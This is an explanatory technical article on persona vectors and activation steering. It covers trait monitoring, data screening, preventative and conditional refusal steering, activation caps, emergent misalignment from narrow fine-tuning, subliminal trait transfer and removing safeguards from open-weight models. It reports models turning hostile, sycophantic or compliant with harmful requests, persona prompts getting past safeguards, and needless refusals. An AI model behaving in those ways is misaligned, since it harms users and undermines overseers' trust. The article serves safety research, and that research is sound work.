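4. The pipeline averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then computes the persona vector by subtraction, like other contrastive steering vectors.

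Averaging over whole answers avoids the weakness of vectors taken from a single answer letter.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models. They call a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly, steerable if it is weak at first but grows with steering, and intractable if steering barely changes it. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, so steering could add little. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b also refused to write any examples for "evil", so the pipeline had nothing to average. A full sweep of layers and strengths took about 10 GPU-hours per trait.

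These directions begin to form during pretraining, before a model is trained to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed them through the saved checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that they changed most early in pretraining and continued to be refined afterwards.

### Watching for drift and screening data

A developer can measure how strongly a trait is active by projecting an activation h onto the persona vector v, which gives h·v / ‖v‖. With v = (2, 0, 0), an activation of (1, 2, 2) has a projection of 1, and (4, 2, 2) has a projection of 4. Chen, Arditi and colleagues measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Much of that correlation came from differences between system prompts that plainly encouraged the trait and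 those that plainly discouraged it, so the projection is better for detecting large shifts than subtle ones. Developers can also use it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The shift along the vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait.

A developer can also check the data before training on it. For each prompt x with training answer y, the original model writes its own answer y′, and the measure is

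projection difference = mean of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

If the training answers have an average projection of 3 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1, the difference of 2 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own average corrects for prompts that produce high projections no matter who answers them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used a similar projection to look for the origin of sycophancy, comparing the datasets from every stage of a model's training. It first checked that the vector could steer sycophancy up and down. A high projection still only suggests that a dataset is a source of sycophancy, because it doesn't show what the model would have learned without that dataset.

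The choice of vector also matters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two differently written corpora that implanted the same seven false facts. Of eight persona vectors, only the one for sycophancy separated the corpora on every fact. A developer who screened with only the "evil" or callousness vector would have ranked the corpora in the opposite order from one who used only the dishonesty or manipulativeness vector.

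### Steering during training

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on data that will also make it hallucinate more often. The company could subtract a hallucination vector whenever the finished model runs. Chen, Arditi and colleagues instead propose adding the vector during fine-tuning and stopping once training ends, which they call preventative steering. Adding the vector reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait. If fitting the data takes a shift of 3 along the vector's direction, and the added vector already supplies 3, the gradient doesn't push the weights to produce that shift.

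Chen and Arditi tested this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each worded in 20 ways. Learning new facts can encourage hallucination, since in both cases the model has to state things it had no grounds for before. Either kind of steering could bring hallucination back to the original level, but the costs differed:

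| | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | – |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | – |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% | Largely preserved |
| Vector subtracted when the model runs | 37% | Substantially lower |

They describe the side effects of preventative steering as minor. But losing 14 points would matter to a company whose whole aim was to teach the facts, though much less than losing 56.

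MMLU says little about safety, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either trait, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and then repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. The compliance figures are for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

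| Trait and model | Trait with strongest steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
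| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering increased, so a developer who measured only general ability would have noticed none of this. Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and that steering mostly counteracted this effect.

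The safety tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The tests also contained only harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing everything would have looked safer.

Tang and colleagues only partly suppressed the traits, whereas Chen and Arditi had completely suppressed hallucination. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Tang and colleagues also used data designed to teach the trait.

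The effect of steering during training depends strongly on the vector's sign. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice, which made about 24% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they subtracted a misalignment vector during training, the rate doubled to about 50% in all three repetitions. Random vectors of the same length didn't raise it. The model apparently compensated for the subtraction by learning more of the trait, the reverse of preventative steering, where adding the vector leads the model to learn less of it.

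### Steering only when a condition is met

A vector that makes a model refuse will make it refuse everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore used two vectors. Their method, CAST, compares the activation with a condition vector c, which represents a kind of request, and adds the refusal vector v only if the comparison passes a threshold θ:

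h ← h + f(h) · αv, where f(h) = 1 if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and 0 otherwise

This leaves out a nonlinear step used in practice. With c = (0, 1, 0) and θ = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2, 2) has a cosine of 0.67 and triggers the refusal vector, while (2, 1, 2) has a cosine of 0.33 and doesn't. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering triggers above or below that threshold.

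Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions, then tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless new prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
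| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without CAST | 76.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, without CAST | 88.4% | 3.0% |

The method brought weakly protected models to about the level of models with extensive safety training, but caused one or two needless refusals per hundred requests. That rate is probably an underestimate, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. Harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test.

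Conditions can also be combined, for example so that the model refuses both hate speech and legal questions. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which would suit a health assistant. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from others. According to *GAPS* (2026), some later methods replace the on-off switch with a trained probe whose output sets the steering strength.

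### Limits along an assistant direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in models' activations that represents the default assistant. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for ordinary answers. Adding this vector made the models keep to their usual identity, while subtracting it made them more likely to take on other identities.

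They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They call this persona drift, although the model doesn't seem to slide steadily. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change since the previous answer poorly (R² of 0.10). The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

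To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection. With v scaled to length one, the rule in each chosen layer is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (1, 2, 2) becomes (2, 2, 2), and (4, 2, 2) stays the same. Ordinary steering would shift both. They set τ so that a quarter of the projections in their role-playing data fell below it, and applied the rule in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

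The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, with no loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the limit, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly 26% to 35% would still work with it. Lu and colleagues also picked the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

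None of the four tests measures needless refusals. When the team added the vector at a fixed strength instead, refusals rose slightly in some models, though the models mostly redirected their answers to harmless content.

The limit may also need recalibrating for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in some language lie below the English minimum, enforcing that minimum will alter ordinary answers.

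### Trained safety prompts

The simplest protection is a written safety prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, with a short prompt of this kind, an early Mistral model still complied with 55% of harmful queries, while models with heavy safety training, such as Llama 2 Chat, began to refuse harmless ones.

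The paper's remedy is to turn the written prompt into a soft prompt and train it to move the activations of harmful queries along the direction associated with refusal and those of harmless queries the opposite way. Rewarding refusals alone wouldn't work, because a prompt that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly.

*Sysformer* (2025) adapts the system prompt to each user message. A small transformer reads both and replaces the system prompt with new vectors, while the main model stays frozen. One part of its loss rewards a fixed refusal to harmful requests, another rewards normal answers to safe ones, and a third keeps the new prompt close to the original to preserve the developer's other instructions. The paper reports gains of up to 80% in refusing harmful prompts and up to 90% in complying with safe ones. These are the best results across several models, so they don't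 show the typical gain.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B less than 5% of the time.

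Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained LoRA modules on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked the adapted models eight open-ended questions on other subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, up from 67% for the earlier models trained on insecure code. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters showed the effect.

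The smallest version of the module was one rank-1 adapter on one matrix of a 14-billion-parameter model. The output of a rank-1 adapter always lies along a single direction, so on the last matrix of a feed-forward block it acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. In the example model, such an adapter would have 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 parameters.

Soligo and colleagues then compared models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The difference between misaligned and aligned answers pointed in similar directions in all of them, and removing the direction found in one model reduced misbehaviour in others. This would explain how such a small module can have such broad effects, since the adapter would only have to activate a representation of a harmful character that the model already has.

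#### Later replies

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment with financial advice and got the same effect, but found it brittle. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent protection disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had also reported a sudden turn in the adapter's weights when misbehaviour began, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent sign of it.

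Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.3% of answers misaligned. The researchers suggest that a larger module can learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, while a rank-1 module can only produce such code by shifting the model toward a character that would write it. A higher rank doesn't always prevent misalignment, though. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, and on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, insecure code had little effect at any rank.

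They also found that the models share less of this direction than it first appears. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. After correcting for this, the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest similarity between any two kinds of data was 0.27, for code and medicine, while repeated runs on the same code data gave 0.75 to 0.84. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction learned from code did not reduce them.

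In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found more overlap in a 3-billion-parameter model. They ranked attention heads by how much each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five for all three kinds of bad advice. Returning the top five to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers made little difference. All the answers used to find the heads came from the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike, and the final test had only nine prompts.

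The replies don't overturn the basic effect, but they weaken the case for one universal direction, so a developer can't count on a single vector to detect or remove every form of the effect. Another defence, inoculation, uses training prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour, so the model can learn it without becoming the kind of character that would produce it unasked. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in Drake and Eberstadt's test.

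### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Bad advice is visible in the training data, but Cloud and colleagues had found that a trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In one example, a teacher model prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single vector. Their teacher was an ordinary model with a system prompt such as "You love cats", and the student was the same model with a rank-8 LoRA module trained on 10,000 filtered number sequences. They measured two average shifts in the residual stream:

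v_teacher = mean of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = mean of [h after training − h before training], both with the neutral prompt

During training, the student's shift turned steadily towards the teacher's. Blank and colleagues then tested whether these vectors caused the transfer:

- When they removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on, even with the system prompt still in place.
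- When they dropped the system prompt and steered the teacher with v_teacher, the trait passed on.
- Undoing the student's shift along v_student removed over half of the learned preference.

A student model can acquire a preference for cats from numbers generated by another model because the vector that makes the other model talk about cats also slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated tokens. A filter can catch the talk about cats, but the other changes are small and specific to that model. A student with the same weights can best imitate them by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

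This explains why traits mostly fail to transfer between different models, whose vectors leave different patterns. It also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students largely picked up the preferences that steering could produce (a rank correlation of 0.75), and they never picked up the four that steering couldn't produce at all.

The finding matters particularly for small modules because, in these language models, the student picked up the preference when trained with a LoRA module, but full fine-tuning didn't raise the preference above its starting level. Plain gradient descent also failed where Adam worked, although another group reports success with more tuning. The account is incomplete because v_student alone doesn't reproduce the student's whole preference. Most of the tests also concern harmless tastes.

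Many developers have a model write the training data for its own adapter. Reading or filtering the data can't rule out that it carries a hidden trait. Using a different model to write the data makes transfer much less likely, and comparing the adapted model's activations before and after training can reveal a shift along a known direction.

### Who controls the modules

A separate module is easy to remove, but this helps only the person who runs the model. A company that serves its own model can limit activations or add a safety prompt to every request, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can omit these protections and attach their own module. Anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its safety training with few resources.

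A merged module is harder to notice, because the result looks like any other complete model. If the original weights W are available, subtracting them from the merged weights W′ will expose an ordinary LoRA module, since the difference W′ − W has a very low rank. This shows that somebody changed the model but not what the change does, so the model still needs testing.

### Rules based on training compute

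Regulators also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI Act set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that uses more than that to modify a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification.

For a model like the example one, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a common estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives

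6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each run that produced a misaligned adapter used a single GPU and one pass through 4,100 examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the example model would take

4 × 8.03 billion × 2.05 million ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

The factor is four because training a small module takes about two thirds of the usual computation. The resulting amount of computation is less than one three-millionth of the threshold. A computed steering vector requires no training.

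The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must write technical documentation and summarise training data, since it would be absurd to require this of everyone who shares an adapter for a house style. But it is a very poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A rule meant to catch dangerous modifications would have to rely on tests of the model before and after the change.
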